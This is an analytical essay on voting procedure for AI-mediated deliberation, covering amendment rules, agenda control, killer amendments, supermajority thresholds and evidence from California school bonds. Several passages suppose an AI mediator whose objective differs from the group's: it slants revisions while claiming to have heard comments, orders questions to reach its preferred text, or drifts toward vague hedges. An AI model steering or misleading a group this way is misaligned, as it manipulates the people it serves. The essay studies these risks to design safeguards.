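In the models and experiments on open rules, whoever proposes an amendment also writes it. AI mediation usually works differently. In the Habermas Machine, members criticise a statement and the system revises it, so the members do not amend the text themselves.

Suppose the first draft is at 80, the reversion is at 20, and the members at 20, 35 and 50 complain that the draft is too strict. A mediator that leans towards 90 can revise the draft to 70, report that it has taken the comments into account, and win the ratification vote by three to two. If the three members had been able to propose and vote on a text at 50, they would have passed it.

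Even a neutral mediator cannot merge all changes mechanically. Two changes to different paragraphs can usually both go in, but when two members change the same sentence in opposite directions, the mediator has to choose between them or write something new. Averaging positions rewards exaggeration. If five members' positions have a mean and median of 50, and the member at 80 claims to want 100, the mean rises to 54 but the median stays at 50. The median is therefore a better rule for numbers. For words, the mediator may be tempted to use a phrase vague enough for both sides. A member at 35 and a member at 65 can each read "appropriate limits" as their own position and vote yes, which leaves the decision to whoever applies the text later.

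The simplest check is verbatim insertion. A participant writes the replacement words, the group votes on them, and the mediator inserts them unchanged. Participants can verify this by comparing the two versions. The mediator may help a participant find the words if the participant approves them before the vote. This help makes amendments easier to propose, which weakens the advantage of members with professional staff.

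Inserting amendments verbatim leaves clumsy and sometimes contradictory texts, so the group will want an editor. The convener can let the mediator produce a smoother version and put it to a vote, but the result depends on what happens if the group rejects it. If rejection means no statement, the mediator regains its earlier power and can move the text away from 50 while editing. If rejection means keeping the clumsy text that the group has just adopted at 50, the group will reject any smoother version that moves away from it. Participants need a copy with the changes marked and enough time to read it, since an editor's most effective change may be replacing "must" with "should".

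This protection weakens when a statement covers several subjects, because a majority may then prefer some substantive change to the adopted text. The danger is greater if the mediator may merge repeatedly. In the repeated-vote model of Ali and colleagues, an agenda setter with enough subjects and enough rounds gets its favourite outcome even under an open rule. Their result applies to a setter who plans several votes ahead, and nobody has shown that a current AI mediator does this. A convener can easily guard against it by allowing only one editing round and letting participants submit a rival merged text.

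With 300 comments from 100 people, a group cannot vote on the exact wording of every comment. The convener could send an amendment to a verbatim vote if, say, ten participants sign it, and pass the other comments to the mediator as advice. This is a modified rule, but here the participants decide which amendments reach a vote. The mediator could still influence that choice if it grouped similar comments and suggested which ones to sign, so participants should be able to search the original comments.

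## The order of votes and amendments meant to defeat a text

An open rule lets participants change the drafter's text, but if several of them propose changes, a chair, the convener or the meeting software has to decide what the group votes on first. If the options lie on a single line and include the median position, and members vote for the nearer text, the order doesn't change the result because the median position wins whenever it comes up. When texts differ in more than one way, whoever sets the order can sometimes choose the result.

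### Three members and three texts

Suppose three members rank the texts A, B and C as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | A |
| Member 3 | C | A | B |

Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each text loses to one of the others. Social scientists call this a majority cycle.

The group votes between two texts, then between the winner and the third. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C go first, C wins and then loses to B. The text introduced last wins in each case, so a chair who wants C can get it by holding it until the second vote.

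This assumes sincere voting, in which members choose the text they prefer of the two in front of them and ignore what comes later. Members who vote strategically look ahead. With C last, they can see that C would beat A but lose to B. Member 1 likes C least, so she votes for B in the first round even though she prefers A, and B wins both votes. The chair still has control, because a chair who wants C and expects members to look ahead can put A last instead.

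The procedure described so far is an amendment agenda, in which the group compares texts two at a time and the winner goes up against the next. In a successive agenda, the group votes yes or no on one text at a time and adopts the first to win a majority. If it rejects all the others, it adopts the last text. A sincere member approves a text only if it is her favourite among those left.

| Agenda | Winner if members vote sincerely | Winner if members look ahead |
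|---|---|---|
| Amendment, A last | A | C |
| Amendment, B last | B | A |
| Amendment, C last | C | B |
| Successive, A first | B | A |
| Successive, B first | C | B |
| Successive, C first | A | C |

Under either procedure and either way of voting, there is an order of votes that makes each text win. A chair who knows how the members rank the texts and whether they think ahead can choose the order that passes the text the chair prefers.

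### How far a series of votes can move a text

Majority cycles can include far more than three texts. Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) considers texts that differ in two or more dimensions and members who prefer whichever text is nearer to their own ideal. Unless some text beats or ties every other, which almost never happens, a series of majority votes can lead from any text to any other. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proves much the same under weaker assumptions about preferences, and notes that the series can end at a text that every member likes less than another available one.

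A hypothetical statement with two clauses, each on a scale from 0 to 100, shows how this can happen. The three members' preferred positions are (20, 20), (80, 20) and (50, 80). The text starts at (50, 40), and the chair puts three replacements to the vote in turn. The table gives each member's distance from each text.

| Text | Member at (20, 20) | Member at (80, 20) | Member at (50, 80) | Who votes for it over the text above |
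|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 40) | 36 | 36 | 40 | – |
| (20, 55) | 35 | 69 | 39 | First and third |
| (85, 85) | 92 | 65 | 35 | Second and third |
| (100, 60) | 89 | 45 | 54 | First and second |

Each replacement wins by two votes to one, but the text ends up further from all three members than it was at the start.

McKelvey's result proves that such a path exists, but somebody still has to find it and lead the group along it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list the conditions for this in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The chair must know everyone's preferences, and members must vote sincerely and respond to tiny improvements. (In the table, the first replacement brings its supporters only about one point closer, so it would fail if they wanted a gain of five.) The chair must also be free to put the starting text first in the order and to call any number of votes, on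 texts that differ from one another by any amount.

Feld and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of votes a chair would need to move a text a given distance. A median line is a line across the space of possible texts with no more than half of the members on either side. If all median lines cross at one point, the text at that point beats every other. Usually they don't, and the smallest circle that touches all of them is called the "yolk". The smaller the yolk, the closer the group comes to having an unbeaten text. If the yolk has radius *r*, a single vote can move the text at most 2*r* further from the yolk's centre. With a radius of 5, a chair needs at least five votes to move the text from 10 to 60 units from the centre.

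Moving the text towards the centre is much easier and never takes more than two votes. The circle in the example above has a radius of about 18.5, which is large because there are only three members, so the text can move far in a few votes. Feld and colleagues expect the circle to be small, relative to the spread of members' positions, in most larger groups.

Limiting how far each replacement can move the text makes moving outward even harder. In Feld and colleagues' example, the radius is 1 and no replacement may move the text more than 6. One vote can then move a text that is 10 from the centre at most 0.58 further out, and a text that is 30 from the centre at most 0.2 further out. Without the limit, one vote could move the text at most 2 further out.

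### Agendas in real committees

Michael Levine and Charles Plott became interested in agendas because their flying club had to decide in one meeting, by majority vote, which aircraft to own. Earlier discussions had cut the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Levine and Plott had preferences of their own and an opportunity to shape the agenda. With hundreds of options left, a group cannot compare every pair, so it has to answer broader questions that each eliminate many options at once.

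They then studied the effect in experiments where committees eliminated options step by step. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range was. According to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the effect was clear when the rules severely restricted conversation among members. In the example with A, B and C, a short conversation would be enough for members 1 and 2 to agree to vote for B when C comes last. An online process in which participants vote alone on screens is closer to the restricted experiments than a meeting where members can talk.

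Committees also did not always drift from one option to another. In a different series of experiments, *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) compared predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The best predictor was consistently the option that no majority would vote to replace. A chair therefore probably has the most influence over the outcome when no such option exists.

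A chair can benefit from setting the order of votes even when the proposals are separate. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in a way that favoured early proposals, and chairs who controlled the order used it to their own advantage. The rest of the committee punished these chairs only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

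### Fixed agendas and proposals in real time

Members can protect themselves better if they see the whole agenda before the first vote. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that when members know the agenda and look ahead, a chair who uses an amendment agenda can obtain only a text that the starting text does not "cover". One text covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every text that beats it also beats the other. The chair can therefore reach any text that beats the starting text, and any text that beats one of those, but no others.

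In the two-clause example, this stops the chair well short of (100, 60). The first replacement, (20, 55), passes because the first and third members like it slightly better than the original. But they can see that accepting (85, 85) next would lead to (100, 60), which both like less than (20, 55), so they vote down (85, 85). They also reject (100, 60), so the group keeps (20, 55). Feld and colleagues calculate that, in general, a fixed amendment agenda can take the text at most 4*r* further from the centre. They add that Shepsle and Weingast regarded the limit as loose, but used examples with only three voters, where the circle tends to be large.

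A successive agenda does not give the same protection. Suppose the chair announces votes on (100, 60), then (85, 85), then (20, 55), with the starting text as the fall-back. Members know that if they reject the first two, (20, 55) will pass. Two of them prefer (85, 85) to (20, 55), so (85, 85) would pass if the first vote failed. Two members also prefer (100, 60) to (85, 85), so (100, 60) passes on the first vote, although all three members prefer the starting text. Ali and colleagues note that this method works for any text that a chain of majority votes can reach. The chair lists the chain in reverse.

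A drafter that chooses each proposal after seeing the last result can also escape the limit on amendment agendas. In their four-option example, the group starts at z and the drafter most wants w. With a fixed amendment agenda, the drafter gets only its second choice, x, by announcing a vote on x and then one on y. A majority prefers z to x, but members know that z would then lose to y, and a majority prefers x to y, so x wins the first vote. With three rounds and the freedom to choose each proposal as it goes, the drafter gets w.

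The drafter's best plan in the model is to propose, in every round, its favourite among the texts that would beat the current one, as if no further rounds were coming. Members who look ahead still pass each proposal, because the outcome after a rejection would be worse for a majority. An AI mediator whose objective differs from the group's could therefore do as well as the drafter in the model without planning several votes ahead. It would only have to predict which texts would pass next and choose the one that best serves its objective.

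The result depends on strong assumptions. One drafter makes all the proposals, everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and each member votes as if her vote decided the matter. The process has a known last round and enough rounds before it. With a finite list of texts and no ties in anyone's ranking, one round fewer than the number of texts is always enough. If the process can go on indefinitely, the drafter in the four-option example gets only y.

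Another condition is that whenever the current text is not the drafter's favourite, some other text must be better for both the drafter and a majority. When members prefer texts nearer their own positions, there almost always is one in three or more dimensions, as noted earlier, but usually not in two. A drafter who wants (100, 60) in the two-clause example could not rely on there being one, because that point lies outside the triangle formed by the three members' positions. When the condition holds, the drafter gets its way even if members largely agree with one another, whereas a fixed agenda would keep such a group close to where it started.

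The condition holds whenever a group divides a fixed amount. Three rounds are then enough under majority rule. Suppose five members each have 20 lines in last year's statement, the drafter wants all 100, and ties count as yes.

- With one round, the drafter proposes taking the lines of two members. The other three lose nothing and vote yes.
- With two rounds, it makes the same proposal first. If that passes, it will take the lines of two more members in the last round. The first two members expect to lose their lines whatever happens, and the fifth expects to keep hers, so these three vote yes.
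- With three rounds, a rejected first proposal would leave only the fifth member with any lines. The other four have nothing left to protect, and they vote for the sequence that takes hers as well.

Real members would probably revolt long before the third vote. The model is best read as a warning about processes where participants have little contact and software chooses each question.

### Killer amendments

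Participants who want no statement can also use the order of votes to defeat a text. A killer amendment is a change that wins a majority and causes a text that would have passed to fail. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, give three conditions, which together form a majority cycle. The original text would beat the reversion (the outcome if no text passes), the amended text would beat the original, and the reversion would beat the amended text.

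The usual example is from 1956, when the United States House of Representatives considered a bill to help pay for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The amendment passed and the bill failed. The following invented numbers, for a chamber of 100, show how this could happen.

| Group | Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
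|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want aid, reject the condition | 30 | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Want aid and the condition | 30 | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Oppose aid | 40 | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

The original bill would pass by 60 votes to 40, but the amendment passes by 70 to 30 and the amended bill then fails by 30 to 70. The 40 opponents succeed because the 30 members who least wanted the bill to fail voted with them for the amendment.

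Those 30 members could have prevented this. If 21 of them had voted against the amendment, it would have failed by 49 votes to 51, and the original bill would have passed. But each would have had to vote against a principle that her constituents cared about and then explain why. Finocchiaro and Jenkins say that on all five killer amendments identified before their study, all of which concerned race, members voted sincerely for fear of losing their constituents' trust.

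Scholars still dispute whether Powell's amendment killed the bill, because the original never came to a vote and it is unclear whether enough southern Democrats supported it. Several later studies cast doubt on that support. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues then found party leaders' advance counts, which listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the bill to pass easily. Most suspected cases have the same gap in evidence, because an amended text goes to the final vote in place of the original. An exception is a funding bill for the College of William and Mary. Legislators voted on its original version two months after the amended one failed.

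Successful killer amendments seem to be very rare. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 alleged killer amendments from the Congresses of 1993 to 1996 and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House votes from 1953 to 2004 for bills that failed after members had amended them and found five likely cases, four of them newly identified.

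This is good evidence that Congress can usually defend itself against such amendments, but weaker evidence about citizens' assemblies. Party leaders in Congress can tell members what an amendment is meant to do, and can often keep it from reaching a vote. An assembly has neither safeguard unless the convener provides it. But assembly members have no constituents to answer to, so they may find it easier to vote against an attractive clause to save the whole text.

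A killer amendment normally needs a second issue, but one can also work in a group whose options lie on one line when some members vote strategically and others don't. In the five-member group, suppose the reversion is 30 and the text is at 50. An opponent proposes 75. The members at 65 and 80 vote for the amendment because it is nearer to them, and the members at 20 and 35 vote for it because they expect the amended text to fail. The amendment passes by four votes to one, then the amended text loses to the reversion by three to two. Finocchiaro and Jenkins cite earlier work that found little evidence that this happens often.

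### Four ways to limit the power of ordering

#### Strategic voting

Voters who look ahead defeat killer amendments, and they also defeat long sequences of votes when the chair has to announce the amendment agenda in advance. But looking ahead requires knowledge that participants in a large assembly rarely have. A convener can help by publishing the agenda, giving members time to talk and holding a non-binding vote on each pair of texts beforehand, though these measures also show a hostile participant which amendment would kill the text.

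#### A fixed or random order

Fixing the order before anyone votes prevents the drafter from adapting it as results come in. Whoever fixes the order still has some influence over the outcome, so a convener might draw the order by lot. With A, B and C, each text then has a one-in-three chance of winning, whether members vote sincerely or look ahead to later votes. The outcome is arbitrary, but nobody can influence it by choosing the order.

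People can still steer the outcome by adding texts. Suppose somebody submits a near copy of A, and members vote sincerely in an amendment agenda. Averaged over all possible orders, one of the two versions of A still wins a third of the time, while B's chance falls to a quarter and C's rises to five in twelve. The copy helps C because it can eliminate B but loses to C. A participant who wants C therefore has a reason to submit copies of A, and few observers would guess the motive.

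*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025) analyzes a procedure that avoids long sequences of votes. Each member chooses whether to propose a text or keep her vote. If more than two propose, a draw selects two proposals, and the members who kept their votes decide between them. In an odd-numbered group whose options lie on one line, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes, and her position is adopted. Other members gain nothing by proposing, since they would give up a vote and lose anyway. With an even number of members, more extreme proposals can also prevail. The analysis does not cover texts with several clauses.

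#### A final vote against the reversion

English-speaking legislatures normally put the status quo last in the order, so whatever survives the amendments has to beat it. In the two-clause example, if members can return to (50, 40) at the end, (100, 60) loses by three votes to none. Feld and colleagues point out that the chair can then do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The chair could still get (80, 55), which is about 21 points from its favourite, while the status quo is about 54 points away. How much this rule protects members therefore depends on how bad the reversion is, as in any ratification vote.

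The final vote also makes killer amendments possible. A convener can prevent this by promising that, if the amended text fails, the group will vote on the original. In the school example, opponents of aid could no longer defeat both versions. If they voted against the amended bill, the original would pass 60 to 40. If they looked ahead, they would vote for the amended bill, which they dislike less, and it would pass 70 to 30.

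#### Voting on all versions at once

If members rank every version on one ballot, no one can exploit the order of votes, but a cycle can remain. A, B and C each beat one rival and lose to the other by the same margin, so any way of choosing a winner has to break a tie.

### Platforms that sort amendments

An online platform may receive hundreds of amendments and use an algorithm to decide which ones participants see and in what order. If it updates the queue after every vote, it has the same freedom as a drafter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. This does little harm if the algorithm orders amendments by date, but it is more dangerous if a language model chooses the next question, because even a slight preference for certain texts could affect every choice. Locking the queue before voting starts removes this freedom, and participants can check that the platform has kept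 to the locked order.

Clustering can have the same effect as an agenda. Suppose the platform groups A and B as similar and first asks members to choose between that pair and C. If members vote for the side that contains their favourite, the pair wins, and A then beats B. If the platform instead groups B with C, B wins, and if it groups A with C, C wins. Each grouping might be defensible, since A and B could share a topic while B and C share a tone. The name the platform gives a cluster, or the text it picks to represent it, may also influence the vote.

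Merging near copies blocks the tactic of submitting copies of A. But someone has to decide how alike two texts must be to be merged, and one word can be the whole point of an amendment. A platform could choose to merge texts only when the people who submitted them agree.

If participants have ranked the versions, the platform can also check whether the order of votes matters by simulating the vote in every order. Five versions have only 120 possible orders, and for longer lists the platform could test a large random sample. If the same text wins every time, the order did not matter. If the winner changes, the platform can publish how often each text won and let the group decide how to choose between them.

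## Supermajority and consensus thresholds

Amendment rules and voting orders decide which texts reach the final vote, but not how many yes votes a text needs to pass. In most of the examples so far, a simple majority was enough. A convener who distrusts the drafter may ask for two thirds, four fifths or unanimity, because a drafter who needs more people's votes has less freedom to write the text it prefers. That reasoning is sound, but a higher threshold also makes it harder for the group to leave a bad reversion point, and it gives more power to the members who mind that reversion least.

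### Three thresholds in the five-member group

The table shows the text that the drafter at 90 obtains with a single offer.

| Reversion | Three of five must agree | Four of five must agree | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The drafter pulls the text upwards, which loses the votes of the members with the lowest positions first. The pivotal member is therefore at 50 under majority rule, 35 under the four-of-five rule and 20 under unanimity. If the pivotal member is at *p* and the reversion *r* is below *p*, the highest text that can pass is 2*p* − *r*, which is 100 − *r* under majority rule. A reversion at or above *p* stays in place.

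The threshold that brings the group closest to the median of 50 depends on the reversion. Unanimity does best when the reversion is 0. When it is 20, the four-of-five rule gives exactly 50, while unanimity leaves the group at 20 and a majority would pass 80, both 30 points from the median. When it is 40, all three rules end 10 points from the median.

In none of these cases does the member at 50 do worse under a higher threshold than under majority rule. But the table assumes an extreme drafter, which makes high thresholds look safer than they are. Under majority rule, a drafter who prefers 50 gets 50 from every reversion in the table. Under the four-of-five rule, this drafter fails when the reversion is 40, because the member at 35 prefers 40 to 50. Under unanimity, the drafter gets only 40 from a reversion of 0 and cannot change a reversion of 20, although four of the five members would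 vote to replace 20 with 50. A high threshold protects the group against a slanted drafter, but it can also block or weaken a fair drafter's proposal.

Under unanimity, the drafter's advantage can be permanent. If an earlier drafter pushed last year's statement to 80, and that statement stands unless the group ratifies a new one, the member at 80 can block any change indefinitely. Under majority rule, the group could return the statement to 50 at the next meeting if someone proposed it.

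A high threshold blocks the most new texts when at least one member can tolerate the reversion, and the fewest when the reversion is terrible, because members who dread a failed vote will accept a wide range of texts. But a failed vote also does the most damage when the reversion is terrible, and a drafter who misjudges the member at 35 will fail more often than one who only has to win over the member at 50.

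A voting rule affects both whether a given proposal passes and which proposal people get to vote on. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) separates these effects. Earlier research on voters who hold different information considered only the first effect and concluded that unanimity is inferior to majority rule. The table above shows only the second effect, which makes unanimity attractive to a group that distrusts its drafter.

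### Cycles and the 64% rule

Thresholds also limit what a chair can do with a majority cycle. In the example with texts A, B and C, each text beats another by two votes to one. A rule requiring more than two thirds of the votes to replace a text would block all three replacements.

With more texts, a cycle can survive a higher threshold. Suppose ten members rank ten texts in the same circular order, each starting one place further along. Nine of the ten then prefer each text to the next, including the last to the first. In general, *N* texts can form a cycle at any threshold up to 1 − 1/*N* (MacIver, 2017, *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*), so no fixed threshold short of unanimity rules out cycles for every possible group.

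Real groups rarely arrange their opinions in perfect circles. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) asked how similar voters must be for a lower threshold to prevent cycles, and found that 64% is enough under two assumptions. The first, in its simplest form, is that each voter prefers whichever text is nearer to her own ideal point. The second is that voters' ideal points are densest in one region of the space of possible texts and thin out steadily from there, with no second cluster and no long tail.

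The reason is geometric. If voters' ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle, a straight line through their average position leaves at most five ninths of the voters, about 56%, on one side. The larger side can grow with more dimensions and other permitted shapes, but it never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, about 63.2%. A side that excludes the average position therefore can't hold 64% of the voters. If 64% prefer text X to text Y, they all lie on the same side of the line made up of points equally far from X and Y. The average position must be on that side too, so it is nearer to X than to Y.

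Every successful vote thus brings the text closer to the average position, so a series of votes cannot return to its starting point, and a chair cannot use one to move the group away from that position. No proposal can replace a text already at the average position. This result is central to Caplin and Nalebuff's 1991 paper, which gives conditions under which the mean voter's favourite text cannot be beaten when a change needs 64% of the vote, even if texts differ in many ways.

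The result constrains a drafter, but loosely. The drafter can never pass a text further from the average than the reversion is, so a reversion far from the average leaves the drafter a lot of room on the other side of it.

The theorem is also of little help to a small group. In the earlier two-clause example, the text started exactly at the three members' average position, yet two of the three, or 67%, voted to replace it, which is above Caplin and Nalebuff's threshold. The theorem applies when members' positions thin out from a centre, and the positions of three separate people do not. The same is true of an assembly of 300 split into three equal camps at those positions, although conveners of polarised assemblies are the most likely to want the theorem's protection.

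Other work suggests that a higher threshold usually helps anyway. Balasko and Cres (1997), in *The probability of condorcet cycles and super majority rules*, treat every possible mix of rankings in a population as equally likely and show that the proportion of these mixes that produce cycles falls as the threshold rises. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, found that from 1268 the Venetians elected their doge under a supermajority rule that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

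### California's lower threshold for school bonds

The best evidence on how a threshold affects a drafter comes from California. From 1984, a school board there could borrow money for buildings if two thirds of local voters approved the bond. In March 2000, the state's voters rejected a proposal to lower this threshold to a simple majority. That November, they passed Proposition 39, which lowered it to 55%.

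*How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025) reproduces the ballot arguments, which were already about what drafters would do. The president of the California State PTA, a parents' and teachers' organisation, called 55% a tough requirement and pointed to overcrowded classrooms. An opponent replied that 62% of bonds had passed since 1996 under the old rule, and asked whether voters wanted every bond, "good or bad", to pass.

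*Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (Grosz and Milton, 2022) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to vote thresholds. In the model, a school board wants more spending than voters do and cannot be certain how a vote will go. When the threshold falls, the board uses part of the slack to ask for more money and part to make victory more likely. A board that wanted the same spending as its voters would propose the same amount as before and win more often. Larger proposals after a cut in the threshold are therefore a sign that boards and voters disagree.

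Grosz and Milton tested this on 4,520 local tax and bond measures from 1995 to 2016. They compared school and community college districts, where the threshold was lowered, with cities and counties, where it stayed the same. Districts asked for $48 more per resident, a rise of 59% (79% when comparing within counties). The yes share fell by 7 to 8 points, less than the 11.7-point cut in the threshold, so boards kept part of the cut as a safety margin. Voters approved more than twice as much money, an increase of about $57 per resident.

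By the end of the period, the yes share had fallen by close to the full 11.7 points. Boards may have taken time to learn how much they could ask for, much as students in laboratory bargaining games asked for more with practice. Approved money increased more in racially mixed districts than in uniform ones. Grosz and Milton read this as a sign of wider disagreement between officials and voters there, though they do not claim that diversity caused it.

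*Fiscal Effects of Voter Approval Requirements on Local Governments* (Cerdan and Rueben, 2003) noted a sharp increase in school bond proposals after 2000. But Grosz and Milton find that over the whole period school districts became no more likely than cities and counties to propose a bond. The districts mostly moved their proposals to even years, because the 55% rule applied only at regular or statewide elections.

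That condition came with several others, which Milyo (2025) lists in comments on the work by Biasi and colleagues. A board needed the votes of two thirds of its own members to use the lower threshold, the tax increase had a ceiling, voters had to see a list of projects, and a citizens' committee had to oversee the spending. Regular elections also bring out different voters, so the 59% measures the effect of the whole reform. State programmes paid half or more of the cost of school buildings but did nothing for city halls. This may also have encouraged school boards to borrow, which would weaken the comparison with cities.

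In preliminary work, Biasi and colleagues estimated a model of school boards and voters from 7,511 bond elections in eight states. In the model, boards and voters disagree partly about what to build, since voters prefer extra classroom space and boards prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. When the researchers simulated a California that had kept the two-thirds rule, investment was substantially lower, the mix of projects changed little, and student achievement grew 19% less. House prices grew about as much as they actually did, which Biasi and colleagues take as a hint that the extra spending under the lower threshold was worth its cost in taxes.

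*Getting the Vote* (Boyson and Liu, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It finds that districts that had struggled to pass bonds before the reform passed more of them afterwards, and that those bonds raised test scores and house prices. Boyson and Liu call the old threshold arbitrary and too strict. Grosz and Milton are more cautious, describing the wider evidence on how school bonds affect students as mixed. *What Works and For Whom?* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer), which covers 29 states, finds that capital spending raises test scores on average, but that the effect differs greatly between types of project.

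Larger proposals and better schools can go together because a two-thirds rule makes the pivotal voter someone well below the median. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the board prefers 90. The pivotal voter is at 45 under a 55% rule and at about 33 under a two-thirds rule. If the reversion is 35, because the old buildings are still usable, the board can pass 55 under the 55% rule and nothing under the two-thirds rule. The median voter is better off with 55. If the buildings are so bad that the reversion is 10, the board can pass 80 under the 55% rule and about 57 under the two-thirds rule, and the median voter is better off with 57. The California results suggest that many districts were in the first position, where the old threshold reduced the drafter's power mainly by preventing any proposal from passing.

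Biasi and colleagues' theory leaves open whether a lower threshold is better overall, because a lower threshold produces bonds that suit voters less, but there may have been too few bonds to begin with.

### Consensus and the member who holds out

Many groups say they decide by consensus, but they mean different things by it. Some require everyone to say yes, while others require only that nobody objects. Under the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization, for example, members have reached consensus if none of those present formally objects. In other groups, a chair declares consensus after listening to the discussion, as largely happened in British Columbia's assembly.

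Under a unanimity rule, each member has a veto, which gives them more power when the group can revise the text and vote again. With the reversion at 0, all five members would accept any text between 0 and 40, so a drafter with a single offer writes 40. If the group keeps revising until everybody agrees, the member at 20 can refuse anything above 20. The others, including the drafter, prefer 20 to 0, so they may give in if they believe she will not, and she then gains the advantage the drafter had. The resulting text, 20, is 30 points from the group's median. A drafter at 90 with one offer under the four-of-five rule would obtain 70, which is only 20 points from it.

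When a group votes until it reaches a threshold, the outcome can depend on who is willing to wait. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, models a committee that votes repeatedly on two alternatives until one reaches the required share, with delay making members worse off. Under simple majority the median voter decides, but a supermajority rule shifts that power to more extreme voters. Kwiek does not conclude that simple majority is best, because it ignores how strongly people feel. Holding out for weeks suggests that a member cares about the result, though she may also have more free time than the others.

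Alexander Hamilton made this complaint more harshly in *The Federalist*, warning that letting a minority block the majority leads to "contemptible compromises of the public good". James Madison, in the same essays, granted that a supermajority could obstruct "hasty and partial measures". Each man's point holds for the five-member group in some rows of the table.

Letting a text pass with one dissent weakens the hold-out a good deal. The member at 20 can then refuse as long as she likes and the other four will go on without her. The member at 35 inherits the power to hold out, but she would use it to get 35, which is nearer the middle. The larger the group, the more dissenters a convener can allow without giving up the protection against the drafter. A threshold of 85% in an assembly of 100 still lets any 16 people block a text together, and no one of them can do it alone. (Some rules go further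 and let a large enough minority object on the strength of a text that nobody has proposed, which is a different kind of safeguard.)

Consensus by silence has the opposite weakness, because the drafter benefits when members are reluctant to object in public. If the reversion is 20 and members dislike objecting publicly as much as they dislike 10 points of distance from their preferred position, the member at 20 will stay quiet about a text at 30 that she would have voted against in a secret ballot. Each additional point of reluctance lets the drafter move the text another point. Once the reluctance exceeds 60 points, the drafter can get unanimous silence for a text above 80, the limit of what a majority would approve in a secret ballot.

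A convener can easily fix this by asking for anonymous written objections, especially online. But a platform that counts people who did not respond as agreeing brings the problem back in a worse form.

### Wording that wins the last votes

A drafter who is one or two votes short can change the text's position or make its wording vaguer, as a mediator that merges conflicting amendments might. With the limit set to stay at 40 if the vote fails, and four of five votes needed to pass a text, no precise text above 40 can pass. But a text that calls for "firm but proportionate limits" might pass unanimously, and if the drafter later decides what the phrase means, the limit will be 90.

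Vagueness on its own does not win votes from careful people. Suppose the members all expect that whoever applies the phrase is equally likely to settle on 30 or 70. Both outcomes are 20 points from the member at 50, so she would rather keep 40. The members at 20 and 35 also vote no. The vague text gets two votes, whereas a precise text at 50 would get three. In this model, where members care only about distance, an uncertain outcome is never better for anyone than its average. So if a vague text passes easily where every precise version has failed, the most likely explanation is that members are reading it differently from one another.

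Loose wording can be reasonable when a group agrees on a principle and trusts a later body to apply it to cases that nobody can foresee. To check whether the wording instead hides disagreement, a convener can ask each participant before the vote what the text would require in three or four concrete cases. If the answers diverge widely, the group has agreed on little more than the wording.

School bond votes provide some evidence that drafters gain from their choice of words. Boyson and Liu analysed the texts of 1,228 Californian ballot questions and found that words such as "aging" and "deteriorating" were associated with more yes votes, even after they controlled for the repairs each measure would pay for. Longer texts that contained no additional information were also associated with more yes votes, as were mentions of statewide budget cuts, which affected every district alike. Texts that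 mentioned a tax increase had approval rates 3.4% lower.

On average, voters also responded well to a promise of "no tax increase". Boards that make this promise generally keep it by issuing bonds that run for up to 40 years and pay all their interest at the end, which makes them extremely expensive. Older voters and those in more politically engaged districts were less easily persuaded. These findings are correlations, because boards do not choose their words at random, but even a small effect can decide a vote that is close to the threshold. Biasi and colleagues cite a $275 million measure in the Fremont Union High School District in 2022 that promised "all funds staying local" and passed with 55.71% of the vote.

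An AI mediator could produce vague wording without anybody asking for it. If its training rewards predicted endorsement, and hedges raise it, training will favour hedges. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer than those of amateur mediators, but the machine only had to find the statement that did best against the other candidates. A system that had to reach 90% or 100% approval would be under more pressure to use vague wording.

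### A passing threshold and a reported level of support

Conveners often announce that a statement "has 80% support". This can mean that the text needed 80% support to pass, or that 80% supported it when someone counted afterwards. A threshold could have influenced the drafting only if the drafter knew about it in advance.

Very different texts can also win the same level of support. In the five-member group, a text at 70 gets 80% support against a reversion of 0, and so does a text at 50 against a reversion of 20. In a direct vote between the two texts, the group would choose 50 by three votes to two.

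If the drafter was looking for the most popular text, 80% support may be the most this group can reach. But a drafter who needed only 80% and had another goal might have passed over many texts with as much support or more.

Seeking the highest possible level of support also has a drawback. With the reversion at 0, every text from 0 to 40 wins all five votes, and a text at 50 wins four. A convener who wants to report unanimity will therefore prefer 40 to 50, which moves the statement towards the member who is happiest with no change. A unanimity rule would have the same effect, even though the group never adopted one.

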